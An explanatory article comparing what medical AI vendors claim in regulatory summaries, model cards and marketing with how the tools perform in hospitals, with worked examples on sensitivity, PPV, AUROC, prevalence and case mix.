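# Medical AI tools: what their developers' descriptions claim and how the tools behave in use

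## Descriptions, claims and behaviour in use: the basic terms

Medical AI tools are software that uses a model trained on past data to help care for patients. Some flag scans that may show a stroke or a bleed, some score the risk that an inpatient will deteriorate, and newer ones built on language models draft clinic notes or answer questions. A hospital thinking of buying one usually starts with a document from the vendor, and has to work out from it what the tool will do on its own wards, with its own patients, scanners and staff.

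A developer description is any text about a tool by the company that makes it. Behaviour in use is what the tool has been measured to do with the patients and in the workflow of a place that has installed it. A tool's behaviour in use can differ from its developer description even if nobody has lied.

### The documents a hospital may have in hand

| Document | Who writes it | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
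| 510(k) summary | The developer, as part of a US application | The regulator, then the public |
| Statement of intended use | The developer | The regulator, buyers and users |
| Model card or vendor brief | Usually the developer, often on somebody else's template | Hospital buyers and AI committees |
| Instructions for use | The developer | The clinicians who operate the tool |
| Product page | The developer | Prospective customers |

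The 510(k) summary is the easiest of these to misread, because the applicant writes it but it appears on the website of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) behind a letter from the agency. A 510(k) is an application to sell a device because it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The federal rules in eCFR's *Content and format of a 510(k) summary* require the applicant to name the predicate, state the intended use and describe the device in terms "such as might be found in the labeling or promotional material". If the case for equivalence relies on performance data, the applicant must also briefly discuss the tests.

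In May, FDA (2026) cleared a stroke version of BriefCase-Triage, a tool sold by the Israeli company Aidoc. Agency staff wrote the clearance letter, and Aidoc wrote the seven pages that accompany it, including every performance figure. In the letter, the agency finds the tool equivalent to its predicate (the earlier device it was compared with) and reminds Aidoc that its labelling must be truthful, but does not predict how the tool will perform at any particular hospital.

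The statement of intended use sets out what the tool is for, who should use it and on whom. Marketing can shape its legal meaning. eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) lets US officials infer what a company intends from its labels, advertising and even spoken statements, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) includes promotional and sales material in its definition of "intended purpose". Under the US rule, however, a firm's knowledge that clinicians are using a cleared device in some other way does not by itself create a new intended use. Behaviour in use can therefore move well outside the description without the description changing.

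Model cards are short structured documents that give a model's purpose, training data, tested performance and limits. The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) compares them to nutrition labels. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2024), whose working group drew on hospitals and software vendors, drafted a template that a vendor, or a hospital that builds its own tools, can fill in and hand over during procurement. The template, CHAI's *Applied Model Card*, is still a draft, and the coalition warns that the card does not replace an outside evaluation. *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI), is a similar summary for tools that hospitals get through their electronic health record supplier. A model card can also be part of another document, as in the sample 510(k) summary in the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial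 Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*.

### Five kinds of claim

Whatever format a description takes, most of the developer's claims are about what the tool does, which patients it is used on, how accurate it is, how independently it works, or what benefit it brings. Aidoc's summary for the stroke tool includes all five kinds of claim.

Claims about function are the plainest. Aidoc writes that its software takes in head CT angiograms (scans that show the brain's arteries), looks for blocked vessels and sends a pop-up notification with a low-quality preview image, without changing the order of the radiologists' queue. Checking this requires system logs more than medical knowledge. The logs need to show how many eligible scans reached the software, how many it processed, whether the alert reached someone who could act, and how fast. Aidoc reports a time to notification of 1.09 minutes,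 against 2.23 minutes for the predicate (the earlier device it was compared with). In a 2024 FDA file on its lung-clot tool, the company explains that its timing covers fetching the exam, removing the patient's identity, uploading the images, analysing them and sending an alert back. Some of those steps depend on the hospital's own systems, so the time may well differ at another site.

A population claim covers the patients, scans and settings for which the developer offers the tool. These can differ between documents about the same product. Aidoc's public model card for its brain-bleed tool, *BriefCase-Triage for Intracranial Hemorrhage (ICH)*, limits use to patients aged 18 and over. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Aidoc ICH* (2024), an entry in a British register of AI products, gives the intended use as all non-contrast head CT exams and shows no age limit. Someone relying on the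 register alone could run the tool on children without knowing about the limit. To check a population claim, a hospital has to compare the ages, scanners and reasons for scanning in the developer's test with its own, then measure accuracy separately in any group that the test barely covered.

Accuracy claims need a reference standard, which is a more reliable way of determining who is ill. For its stroke tool, Aidoc used the majority vote of US board-certified radiologists. A hospital that wants to confirm the figures has to make the same comparison on its own patients, including those the tool did not flag, because any missed cases are among them.

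Then there is the degree of autonomy. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the agency offered in August 2026 for discussion only and not as guidance, includes a scale for this. A consultancy's summary, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), gives it in four steps:

- information that does not direct anyone to act, such as a cardiovascular risk score
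- information that does direct action, such as a push to seek emergency care
- action under a clinician's supervision
- action with no supervision

By Innolitics' account, adding "talk to your doctor" to an output does not move it down the scale.

Aidoc puts the stroke tool near the bottom, saying that it notifies clinicians, who remain responsible for viewing the full images. Testing the algorithm cannot confirm this description, because it depends on how clinicians behave. Someone would have to check the viewing logs for how often clinicians act on the preview alone, how often they overrule an alert, and whether unflagged scans now wait longer than before.

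Benefit to patients is the hardest claim to confirm, because it takes a comparison of care with and without the tool, ideally with patients assigned at random. Regulators often do not ask for one. According to a report from a summit held by the medical journal JAMA, clearance "does not necessarily require demonstration of improved clinical outcomes" (quoted in a 2026 overview by Tobey, Carr and colleagues, *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare*). Developers tend to claim benefit anyway, with varying caution. On its website, Aidoc writes only that its brain-bleed tool may have the potential to sort a busy worklist, "ultimately improving patient care". In the stroke summary, the company states more firmly that a suspected case receives attention earlier than it otherwise would. The evidence for that claim is time to notification, which measures when the alert arrives but not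 when anybody reads the scan.

*Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* compared radiologists' work with and without an AI triage system for brain bleeds. Reports on scans with a bleed took 147.1 minutes on average without the system and 149.9 minutes with it, a difference that chance could explain. Radiologists were no more accurate with the system, and their specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.3%. The study did not measure patient outcomes, but the most obvious way for a triage tool to help patients is to speed up reporting, and the study found no such improvement.

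### Accuracy in 1,000 patients

Nearly every accuracy figure in a developer's description is calculated from a table with four cells. For example, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity might be used on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the condition.

| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the tool flags, in this example 45 of 50. Specificity is the share of well patients whom it leaves unflagged, 855 of 950. Prevalence is the share of all the patients assessed who have the condition, here 5%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are ill, 45 of 140, or 32%. So at this prevalence, a tool that its developer can fairly describe as 90% sensitive and 90% specific is wrong about two alerts in every three. This happens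 even though the tool is working as described, because there are nineteen well patients for every ill one, and the 10% of well patients it flags (95) outnumber the 90% of ill patients it flags (45).

The counterpart of PPV is negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who are well, which here is 855 of 860, or 99.4%. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because a program that never flagged anybody would reach 95%. That program would also have a higher overall accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, than the real tool (95% against 90%). This is a good reason for the AMA's advice that physicians be wary of a single headline metric such as accuracy.

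PPV depends on prevalence, so a PPV reported without the prevalence is hard to use. In the May 2026 FDA file, Aidoc gives the stroke tool a sensitivity of 81.4%, a specificity of 85.5%, a PPV of 38.4% and a negative predictive value of 97.6%. These figures imply that about 10% of patients have a blocked vessel, but Aidoc does not state that share in the summary, so a buyer has to calculate it from the other figures.

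Most tools compute a score first and flag a patient when the score passes the alert threshold. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a lower threshold raised sensitivity in the example to 96% and cut specificity to 80%, the tool would find 48 of the 50 ill patients, three more than before, but false alerts would double to 190 and PPV would fall to 20%. An emergency department might accept the extra false alerts to find those three patients, but a ward whose nurses already ignore half their alarms probably should not. The threshold may also differ between customers. Aidoc's 2024 tests of the lung-clot tool covered more than one operating point, or threshold setting.

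The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the tool scores a random ill patient above a random well one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs. In 45 × 855 of them, or 81%, the ill patient is flagged and the well one is not, so the ill patient must have the higher score. In 5 × 95 of them, or 1%, the reverse is true and the order must be wrong. The order of the other 18% cannot be worked out from the table, so the same four cells are compatible with any AUROC from 0.81 to 0.99. Nor can a hospital work out from an AUROC alone how many false alerts to expect on a given night. The AUROC does allow a quick comparison of how well patients are ranked. For example, the developer of a hospital sepsis model reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, while outside researchers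 measured 0.63.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates that then occur. Of 200 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, for example, about 20 should turn out to be ill. AUROC ignores the size of the predicted risks, so if a fault doubled every risk that a tool produced, the AUROC would stay the same because the patients would still be in the same order. A hospital that alerts at a fixed risk of, say, 20% would notice the fault at once, because it would start getting alerts for patients whose predicted risk had been between 10% and 20%.

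### When a claim and a measurement disagree

When a hospital's own test gives a worse figure than the vendor's, the vendor's claim may be false, but the test alone cannot establish that. A claim is false if it fails under the conditions that the developer described. For example, if somebody reran the lung-clot tool on Aidoc's own 499 test scans and got 80%, the company's reported figure of 94.39% would be false. Outsiders seldom have the original scans, so they can rarely make this check. Claims about function are easier to disprove, because a tool that skips eligible scans leaves a record of doing so.

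Far more often, I would guess, the claim is true and concerns other conditions.

In the lung-clot file, Aidoc reports 94.39% for both sensitivity and specificity. The data come from six US sites and exclude scans with motion blur, severe metal artefacts or badly timed contrast dye, which hospitals produce every day. For its 2026 stroke test, Aidoc excluded only scans with an inadequate field of view, so the two tests' figures were not measured under like conditions. On its website, Aidoc gives the brain-bleed tool a PPV of 93.4%, which fits a test set in which about half the scans show a bleed. At a prevalence of 5%, the same sensitivity and specificity give a PPV of 43%. Aidoc accurately labels its figure an upper threshold, but a hurried reader could still take it for a forecast.

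Other claims are too vague to test. The AMA's warning signs include "validated" with no account of how, an intended user as broad as "clinicians in the ambulatory setting", and a claim of no notable biases without results for subgroups of patients. In the sample card that CHAI published for Aidoc's brain-bleed tool, the entry for known biases or ethical considerations is "None". Elsewhere on the card, Aidoc reports that it found no significant effect of age, gender or location on performance in 220 scans, and that it had no data on race. "None" could mean either that those three checks on a small sample found no significant effect, which another team could try to reproduce, or that the tool has no biases, which nobody has tested. Until Aidoc specifies which it means, local measurements can't confirm or contradict the entry.

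A tool can perform worse than its developer's figures on one measure and better on another. In *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model*, Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2025) tested an unnamed brain-bleed detector on 48,208 head scans, 3,136 of them with a bleed. They used a language model to extract the reference standard from radiologists' reports. Sensitivity was 81.5%, below the 93.6% in the tool's FDA clearance, but specificity was 97.4%, above the clearance figure of 92.3%. At the clearance rates, the tool would have missed about 200 bleeds and raised about 3,470 false alerts on these scans, for a PPV of roughly 46%. The measured rates imply about 580 missed bleeds and 1,170 false alerts, for a PPV of roughly 69%.

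Chavoshi and colleagues judged that the tool performed worse than its clearance figures, and it was worse at catching bleeds. Part of the shortfall may be due to the mix of patients, since the tool found only 75.2% of small bleeds and 66.8% of chronic ones. However, a harder mix of bleeds would not explain why specificity was higher than in the clearance figures. A higher alert threshold would both lower sensitivity and raise specificity, and a hospital could ask the vendor whether the threshold had changed.

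## What developers' descriptions say and leave out

### From the developer's test to the product page

After testing a medical AI tool, a company has the results for each site and scanner, the cases it excluded and the thresholds it tried. Hospitals receive a much shorter description, and details are left out for different reasons at different stages.

Some information is missing from developers' descriptions because it was never collected. Accuracy figures from stored scans are often enough for clearance under the 510(k) route. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) argue in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that financial incentives discourage further testing. By their account, AI start-ups depend on short funding cycles in which investors look for clearance, and reimbursement policies cover cleared devices even without evidence that they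 improve patient outcomes. A prospective trial, which enrols patients and then follows them, is expensive and may have disappointing results. The company may also have replaced the software by the time the trial ends.

A developer's application to the regulator can be detailed, but the public sees much less of it. FDA says its review covers overall safety and effectiveness, including whether the company's study suits the intended use. When the agency added 211 devices to its AI list in July 2025, it released summaries that omitted most of what the applicants had submitted, according to Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) attributes the difference to legal and confidentiality constraints. Developers have their own reasons to keep the public version short. *A trustworthy AI reality-check*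 (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) mentions intellectual property and trade secrecy, particularly around training data. Applicants also follow no common format, according to *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023), so an experienced company and a newcomer may publish different amounts of detail about similar products.

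Product pages are written for buyers and differ from developers' other descriptions in wording as well as length. One of Clark and colleagues' examples is NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system for the brain's blood vessels. In its 510(k) summary, the manufacturer describes a system for measuring and displaying the speed of blood flow, as an adjunct to standard practice. In its advertising, it promotes "cutting-edge AI" and says that the system captures blood flow data "to identify brain illnesses and diseases". The advertising mentions AI, which the summary does not, and describes something close to a diagnostic instrument rather than a measuring one. The incentive is plainly to sell, but companies that go too far risk an FDA warning letter. Device makers often receive these letters over claims that are not in their approved labelling, according to McCarty (2023), in *JAMA authors see problems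 with failures to acknowledge the use of AI*.

### Marketing compared with clearance

To find out how common such mismatches are, Clark and colleagues screened about 3,500 devices that the FDA had cleared between November 2021 and March 2022. They found summaries for about 1,100 of them and kept the 119 whose software resembled that of devices on the FDA's AI list. Then they compared each summary with the company's public marketing.

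The web page and the summary agreed for 96 devices (80.7%). Fifteen devices (12.6%) were "discrepant", meaning the web page mentioned AI or used terms such as "machine learning", "algorithm" or "predictive analytics", while the summary did not mention AI and the device was not on the FDA's list. Another eight (6.7%) were "contentious", because the marketing only hinted at AI with words like "smart". For 52 of the 96 devices in agreement, neither document mentioned AI. Excluding those leaves 67 devices with AI, or a hint of it, in at least one document. Of these, 15 (22%) were discrepant, which is the more useful rate for a buyer considering something sold as AI.

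The study does not establish which of the two documents is wrong. A company may have put AI in its product and left it out of the summary, or it may have called ordinary software AI to help sell it. The FDA's list is little help in deciding. MedTech Dive, which tracks the list, reports that the agency compiles it from product codes and device summaries and does not present it as exhaustive. A device whose summary doesn't mention AI is therefore likely to be missing from the list, so the two conditions for "discrepant" largely overlap.

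The categories are also open to interpretation. Clark and colleagues accepted a summary as evidence of AI if it mentioned proprietary algorithms used for diagnostic calculations. The longer part of NovaGuide 2's summary does mention an algorithm, yet the device is their example of a discrepant one, and another reader could have classified it differently. Clark and colleagues also had trouble getting marketing material, since many companies give it only to buyers who ask for a demonstration, and they had no access to what sales teams say in meetings.

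The marketing for the 15 discrepant devices mentioned AI, but their clearance summaries did not. McCarty's report instead presented the finding as a failure by companies to acknowledge AI, and added that the FDA does not require marketing to disclose it. Clark and colleagues wrote that they did not mean to suggest the devices were unsafe. They compared whether the web pages and summaries described the devices as using AI, and did not check whether the accuracy figures, patient groups or benefits matched. The share of companies that overstate these in their marketing could be higher or lower than 12.6%.

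### Intended use statements

The statement of intended use should be the most careful sentence a developer writes, because it defines what counts as proper use. In Europe it is hard to find because manufacturers rarely publish it. For *How AI should be used in radiology* (2024), van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues requested statements for 203 radiology products with a CE mark (the sign that a product may be sold in the European Union) and received 157. After removing duplicates and discontinued products, they had 139.

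Researchers checked each statement for six items from international standards: the medical indication, the part of the body, the patients, the users, the setting and the way the tool works. Only seven statements had all six, and 78 had three or fewer. Most developers named the body part (115) and how the tool works (116), but only 29 described the intended patients and only 24 the setting. Statements for triage software were especially uneven. Of 18, 17 named the condition and the user, but only two named the patients. Statements for products certified under the current, stricter European regulation described the patients more often (10 of 32) than those for products certified under the old directive (19 of 107).

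Contemporary Pediatrics' *Pediatric AI devices remain rare, face longer FDA review* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of the indications-for-use statements for FDA-authorised AI devices give no information about age.

Fifty-six of the 139 statements contained a disclaimer, and van Leeuwen and colleagues judged that 13 of these disclaimers contradicted the product's claim. One developer wrote that its chest X-ray tool lists suspected findings and shows where they are, but added in the same statement that the tool is "not intended to be used as a diagnostic device" or to help in deciding how to manage the patient. A radiologist seems to have little other use for a list of suspected findings. Such a disclaimer probably does little harm to sales, and the company can point to it if a clinician relies on the output and is wrong.

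Some of the 13 cases are less clear. Six involved wording such as "not for diagnostic use", and seven involved wording such as "act per the standard of care". A clinician can act on a triage alert and still follow the standard of care, so some of those seven look more like clumsy drafting than contradiction. Three of the researchers scored the first 30 statements together and agreed on definitions, but a single researcher scored each later statement and took doubtful cases to a meeting. The vendors of 46 products never answered, so it is impossible to know whether their statements were better or worse.

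### What FDA files contain about testing

The largest audits cover the public files on the FDA's website. Windecker, Baj and colleagues reviewed the files of all 903 AI devices that the agency had listed by August 2024 (*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, 2025). Developers reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and stated that they had not done one for 218 (24%). For the other 180, the files left it unclear whether a study had been done. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, meaning that they used existing records, 41 were prospective without randomisation, and 12 were randomised trials. Developers did not state the design of the other 259, more than half.

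In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed 691 devices cleared by July 2023. Developers gave a sample size for 323 of them, with a median of 300, and described the demographic make-up of the test population for only 31 (4.5%). Lin and colleagues found at least one journal article for 272 devices (39.4%). The share seems to be similar for European products. An earlier survey, cited in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, found peer-reviewed performance data for 36 of 100.

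Both teams read largely the same files, so their counts ought to be close. On several points they are not.

| Reported in the FDA file | Windecker and colleagues, 903 devices | Lin and colleagues, 691 devices |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | 246 (27%) | 368 (53%) |
| Randomised trial | 12 (1.3%) | 6 (0.9%) |
| Sensitivity | 183 (20%) | 166 (24%) |
| Information by sex | 145 (16%) | 49 (7%) |
| Information by age | 117 (13%) | 37 (5%) |

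Different definitions can explain the first row, but the extra year of devices cannot, because adding devices to a list does not reduce the number with a stated design. Lin and colleagues counted software verification and comparisons with an earlier device as study designs, while Windecker and colleagues recorded only whether a clinical study was retrospective, prospective or randomised. On sex and age, Lin and colleagues asked whether the developer had reported performance separately for each group. Windecker and colleagues appear to have accepted a broader range of subgroup information, including the make-up of the study population. So Lin and colleagues' figure of 7% of devices with results by sex and Windecker and colleagues' figure of 16% with information by sex can both be right. Windecker and colleagues' headline figure is 28.7% because they divided by the 505 devices with a clinical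 study, not by all 903.

Disclosure has improved in some areas. Lin and colleagues found subgroup assessments in 19.3% of files from 2021 onwards, compared with 2.5% of earlier files. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports race or ethnicity data for 15.5% of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, and complete sensitivity and specificity figures for fewer than a fifth. But the share of devices with a journal article fell from 43.7% before 2021 to 31.9% after. Newer devices have had less time to appear in publications, which may explain some of the fall.

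### Trials and patient outcomes

Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for registered clinical trials and published outcome studies of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. Twelve of these had posted results on the registry, and 12 had a journal article. The main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for health in 28 of the 34 trials, and a process measure such as workflow in three. Only three trials (0.2% of all devices) had a main outcome that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function.

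Radiology had 1,059 devices but only three trials linked to them. Of the 34 trials overall, 25 enrolled 500 people or fewer, nine included any subgroup analysis, and industry sponsored 32.

These numbers depend heavily on where Abulibdeh and colleagues looked. They found registered trials by following the registry links on the FDA's summary pages, some of which were not available in full. This method would miss a trial that a university ran after clearance if the company's file did not link to it, which may be one reason nearly all the trials they found were industry-sponsored. They also ran an automated literature search by product and company name, which would miss any article that did not name the product, such as Chavoshi and colleagues' test of a brain-bleed detector.

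Windecker and colleagues' audit allows a rough check. In files that end 15 months earlier, they counted 53 devices with a prospective or randomised study. Abulibdeh and colleagues found 34 linked trials, four of which they classify as not prospective. The 2.5% figure is therefore the share of devices whose public file leads to a registered trial, and the share with any prospective testing must be higher.

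The count of three is also narrowly defined. Abulibdeh and colleagues classified each trial by its primary endpoint, the one measure that investigators name in advance as decisive, so a trial that recorded deaths as a secondary measure does not count. The title's phrase "actually tested on patient outcomes" is therefore too strong for the method. But other research supports the main point, that developers rarely publish evidence about outcomes. Lin and colleagues, working from the text of the summaries, also found patient outcomes for just three devices, out of 691. Abulibdeh and colleagues' paper does not compare these devices with ones that do not use AI, as its limitations section acknowledges. The 510(k) route requires little such evidence for those either, so the shortage may be a feature of American device regulation generally.

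### Scores for completeness

Fehr and colleagues scored the public information on 14 radiology products sold in Europe, all in a medium-to-high risk class. They searched vendor websites, open-access articles with a company co-author and the European device database for answers to 55 questions about intended use, development, ethics, validation and limits, giving one point for full information and half a point for partial information. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. Eleven of the 14 vendors fully described the intended use, but seven published nothing about their training data. Only four of the products were in the European database, and one entry recorded a clinical investigation in China without giving its results.

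Products with a journal article scored between 22.7% and 60.9%, and products without one scored between 6.4% and 11.8%. This makes sense because scientific articles, unlike web pages, have to describe their data and methods.

Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, examined a single vendor's documentation for 12 prediction models in use. They combined 15 reporting guidelines into a list of 220 items, and the median document covered 39% of them. The documents covered the items that most guidelines request better than they covered external validation and fairness. Few vendors would try to satisfy all 15 guidelines at once, so the low overall score is less serious than it seems. The weakness on external validation matters more, because a hospital needs that information to judge whether a model will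 work outside the place where the vendor built it.

Neither score measures quality. Fehr and colleagues state that theirs does not show whether the information is correct or technically sound. One researcher did the scoring, spending at most ten minutes on each vendor's website. A company could raise its score by writing more without changing its software, and an excellent product with a poor website would score badly.

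### What a gap in a document can mean

All of these audits measure documentation, and their limitations sections give good reasons to be cautious about drawing conclusions about the tools themselves. Windecker and colleagues looked only at the FDA's website and note that companies may have given the agency information that never became public. Some products, such as software that only builds worklists, may not need a clinical performance study. Lin and colleagues add that developers may carry out further safety assessments after clearance, and that it is hard to match articles to devices when the name changes between submission and publication. Lui and Wang note that the absence of subgroup results from a summary does not establish that the reviewers never considered subgroups.

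It is just as easy to read too much into a result that is reported. Suppose a developer tests a tool on 300 patients, the median in Lin and colleagues' audit, and half of them are ill. A group that makes up a tenth of the sample would include 15 ill patients. If the tool flags 14 of them, the developer can report a sensitivity of 93% for that group, but with so few patients the true figure could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. An auditor would still mark subgroup results as reported, just as for a study with thousands of patients in each group.

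How much a gap in a description matters depends on the reader. For a researcher, a missing age breakdown is weak evidence that developers do not test their tools on older patients. But a hospital that has to decide on a tool next month cannot use results the company has not shared. Abulibdeh and colleagues make a similar argument. They accept that missing public evidence need not mean poor oversight by the FDA, but without that evidence clinicians and patients cannot independently assess whether a device improves care. A buyer can reasonably treat "unreported" as "unknown" and ask the vendor for the results before signing.

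A reader can rely on a description for the predicate device, the date of clearance, the type of scan that the tool accepts and the wording of its intended use, which are all matters of record. Admissions are also fairly safe to believe, because a developer gains nothing by understating its evidence. For example, there is little reason to doubt a company that writes that it did no clinical study, as companies did for 218 of the devices in Windecker and colleagues' audit. Reported accuracy usually reflects what the developer found on its own test set.

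Readers cannot tell from a developer's description how accurate a tool will be at another hospital, whether it works equally well for all the patients there, or whether it improves anyone's health. The description may not match the product now on sale, since Fehr and colleagues could not establish whether the information they scored described the latest software version. Clark and colleagues' comparison also casts doubt on whether descriptions reliably show that a tool uses AI.

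### Using public records to predict performance

If a file with little information were a reliable sign of a poor tool, a buyer could still use it as a warning. Researchers have looked for such a link in recalls, which are public and easy to count. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found that recalls were uncommon, tended to come soon after clearance, and mostly involved products without clinical validation.

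Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, compared recall rates among 903 devices, 43 of which their makers had recalled. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true ratio, ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so their recall rate could be slightly lower than that of devices with published studies or much higher. The paper's conclusion that missing information "was associated with a higher hazard of recall" is therefore stronger than the estimate supports.

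Recalls are also a poor measure of accuracy. In Windecker and colleagues' data, 67% of the recalled products included hardware, compared with 24% of those still available. A scanner with an AI feature can need a recall for reasons unrelated to AI, and its maker may not have needed to run a clinical study of the AI. That alone could produce a link between missing studies and recalls. The recall reasons Lin and colleagues list include a low battery, a cracked probe handle, and grease that left marks on head scans. They also include flipped images and wrong radiation doses, which are serious software faults. Low sensitivity, the kind of failure an accuracy claim concerns, appears once in a table of 40 devices.

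*PROACTIVE-AI* (Oliveira Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa, 2026) presents a dashboard that, according to the paper's title, predicts how FDA-approved AI software will perform in real clinical use. The dashboard has a chart of which devices served as predicates for which others, a timeline of clearances and recalls, and a risk calculator. The calculator is a machine-learning model trained on public records of about 1,300 devices, using features such as the company, the number of predicates and the number of patients in clinical trials. It predicts whether a device belongs to the recalled group.

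On 261 devices held back from training, the model had an AUROC of 0.961. The published rates imply that it caught 10 of the 12 recalled devices and wrongly flagged three others. Its accuracy of 98.1% is less remarkable, since a model that never predicted a recall would have scored 95.4%.

The way Oliveira Grasel and colleagues prepared the data casts doubt even on that result. The recalled and non-recalled devices came from two datasets with different columns, 82 in one and 21 in the other. Where the recalled set lacked a column, they first entered "Unavailable", then had a large language model fill in missing values, mostly for the recalled devices. The classifier may have learned to spot this difference in processing. The language model may also have known about some of the recalls when it filled the gaps. The researchers then split the devices at random into training and test sets. Since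 the classifier is meant to score devices at the moment of clearance, a fairer test would have trained it on older clearances and tested it on newer ones.

The study did not check the dashboard against hospital measurements of sensitivity, false-alert rate or patient outcomes, so a tool that missed a fifth of brain bleeds for years without a recall would count as a success. A simple check would be to take cleared tools that hospitals have tested on their own patients and see whether those with high risk scores fell furthest below their developers' figures.

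## Why an accuracy figure changes from one setting to another

A developer can measure a tool's accuracy carefully, report it honestly and still publish a figure that other hospitals cannot reproduce. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, trace this problem back to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which then failed on outside data. They argue that hospitals should expect this of any model trained on clinical records. They count a new time as well as a new place as a new site, so a tool can also fail to transfer from one period to another at the same hospital.

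Some causes are mistakes that a developer could have avoided, and others are real differences between hospitals. Lasko and colleagues knew of no experiment that had measured which kind reduces accuracy more, though they suspect that the real differences cause many of the failures.

### Prevalence

Suppose that a tool's sensitivity and specificity stay exactly the same when it moves to a new hospital. Its PPV still changes, because PPV depends on prevalence:

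PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The top of the fraction is the share of all patients who are ill and flagged. The bottom adds the share who are well and flagged, so it covers all flagged patients. Here is the tool from the earlier constructed example, with both rates at 90%, used on 1,000 patients in three places.

| Prevalence | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
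|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

In a screening programme where 1% of people are ill, eleven of every twelve alerts from this tool would be false. A hospital that knows its own prevalence can calculate its share of false alerts if the developer gives sensitivity and specificity.

The conversion is only a partial fix, because sensitivity and specificity tend to shift with prevalence too. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain why in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Many illnesses are defined by a cutoff on a continuous scale, such as a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L for diabetes. Every measurement has some error, so most of the people misclassified are close to the cutoff. Where diabetes is rare, the few people who have it tend to be only just over the cutoff, and a small error is enough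 to miss them. Most people without it are far below the cutoff and hard to misclassify. Sensitivity therefore falls and specificity rises. In their simulation, each varied by about 30% as prevalence changed.

Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in a large sample of published studies of real diagnostic tests, where higher prevalence went with higher sensitivity and lower specificity.

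Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how this can mislead a family doctor. A test for bacterial infection has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity in a study that compared patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic. At a prevalence of 10%, those figures give a PPV of 78%. A second study, in the general population, finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which give a PPV of 50% at the same prevalence. A doctor who used the right prevalence but took the accuracy figures from the first study would prescribe antibiotics far too confidently.

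### Case mix

Prevalence has no direct effect on the AUROC, which compares one random ill patient with one random well patient however many there are of each. The AUROC does depend on which well patients are in the comparison. Suppose that some are easy to rule out, such as a young adult in for a minor operation, and others are hard, such as someone with a fever and a racing heart who is nevertheless going to be fine. The chance that a random well patient is an easy one equals the easy patients' share of the well. So the overall figure is a weighted average:

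AUROC = (share easy × AUROC against easy patients) + (share hard × AUROC against hard patients)

In a constructed example, a developer's hospital and a specialist centre use the same risk score and have the same kind of ill patients, but differ in their patients without the illness. The score's AUROC is 0.95 when those patients are easy to tell apart from ill ones and 0.65 when they are hard to tell apart. At the developer's hospital, 80% are easy and 20% are hard, so the AUROC is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.89. At the specialist centre the shares are reversed, so it is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.71.

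Specificity is also an average over easy and hard patients. Suppose that, at a threshold that catches 90% of ill patients, the score leaves unflagged 85% of the easy patients without the illness but only 25% of the hard ones. If easy patients make up 80% of those without the illness at the developer's hospital and 20% at the specialist centre, specificity is 73% at the hospital and 37% at the centre. With a prevalence of 5% in both places, there are about 257 false alerts per 1,000 patients at the hospital and about 599 at the centre. Nurses at the centre would reasonably conclude that the vendor had oversold the product.

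Case mix can also make a tool look more accurate. Lasko and colleagues point out that performance can improve at a new hospital with more easy patients, and that someone could exploit this by filling a test set with them. Leaving out blurred scans, as Aidoc did in its lung-clot test, also raises the figure.

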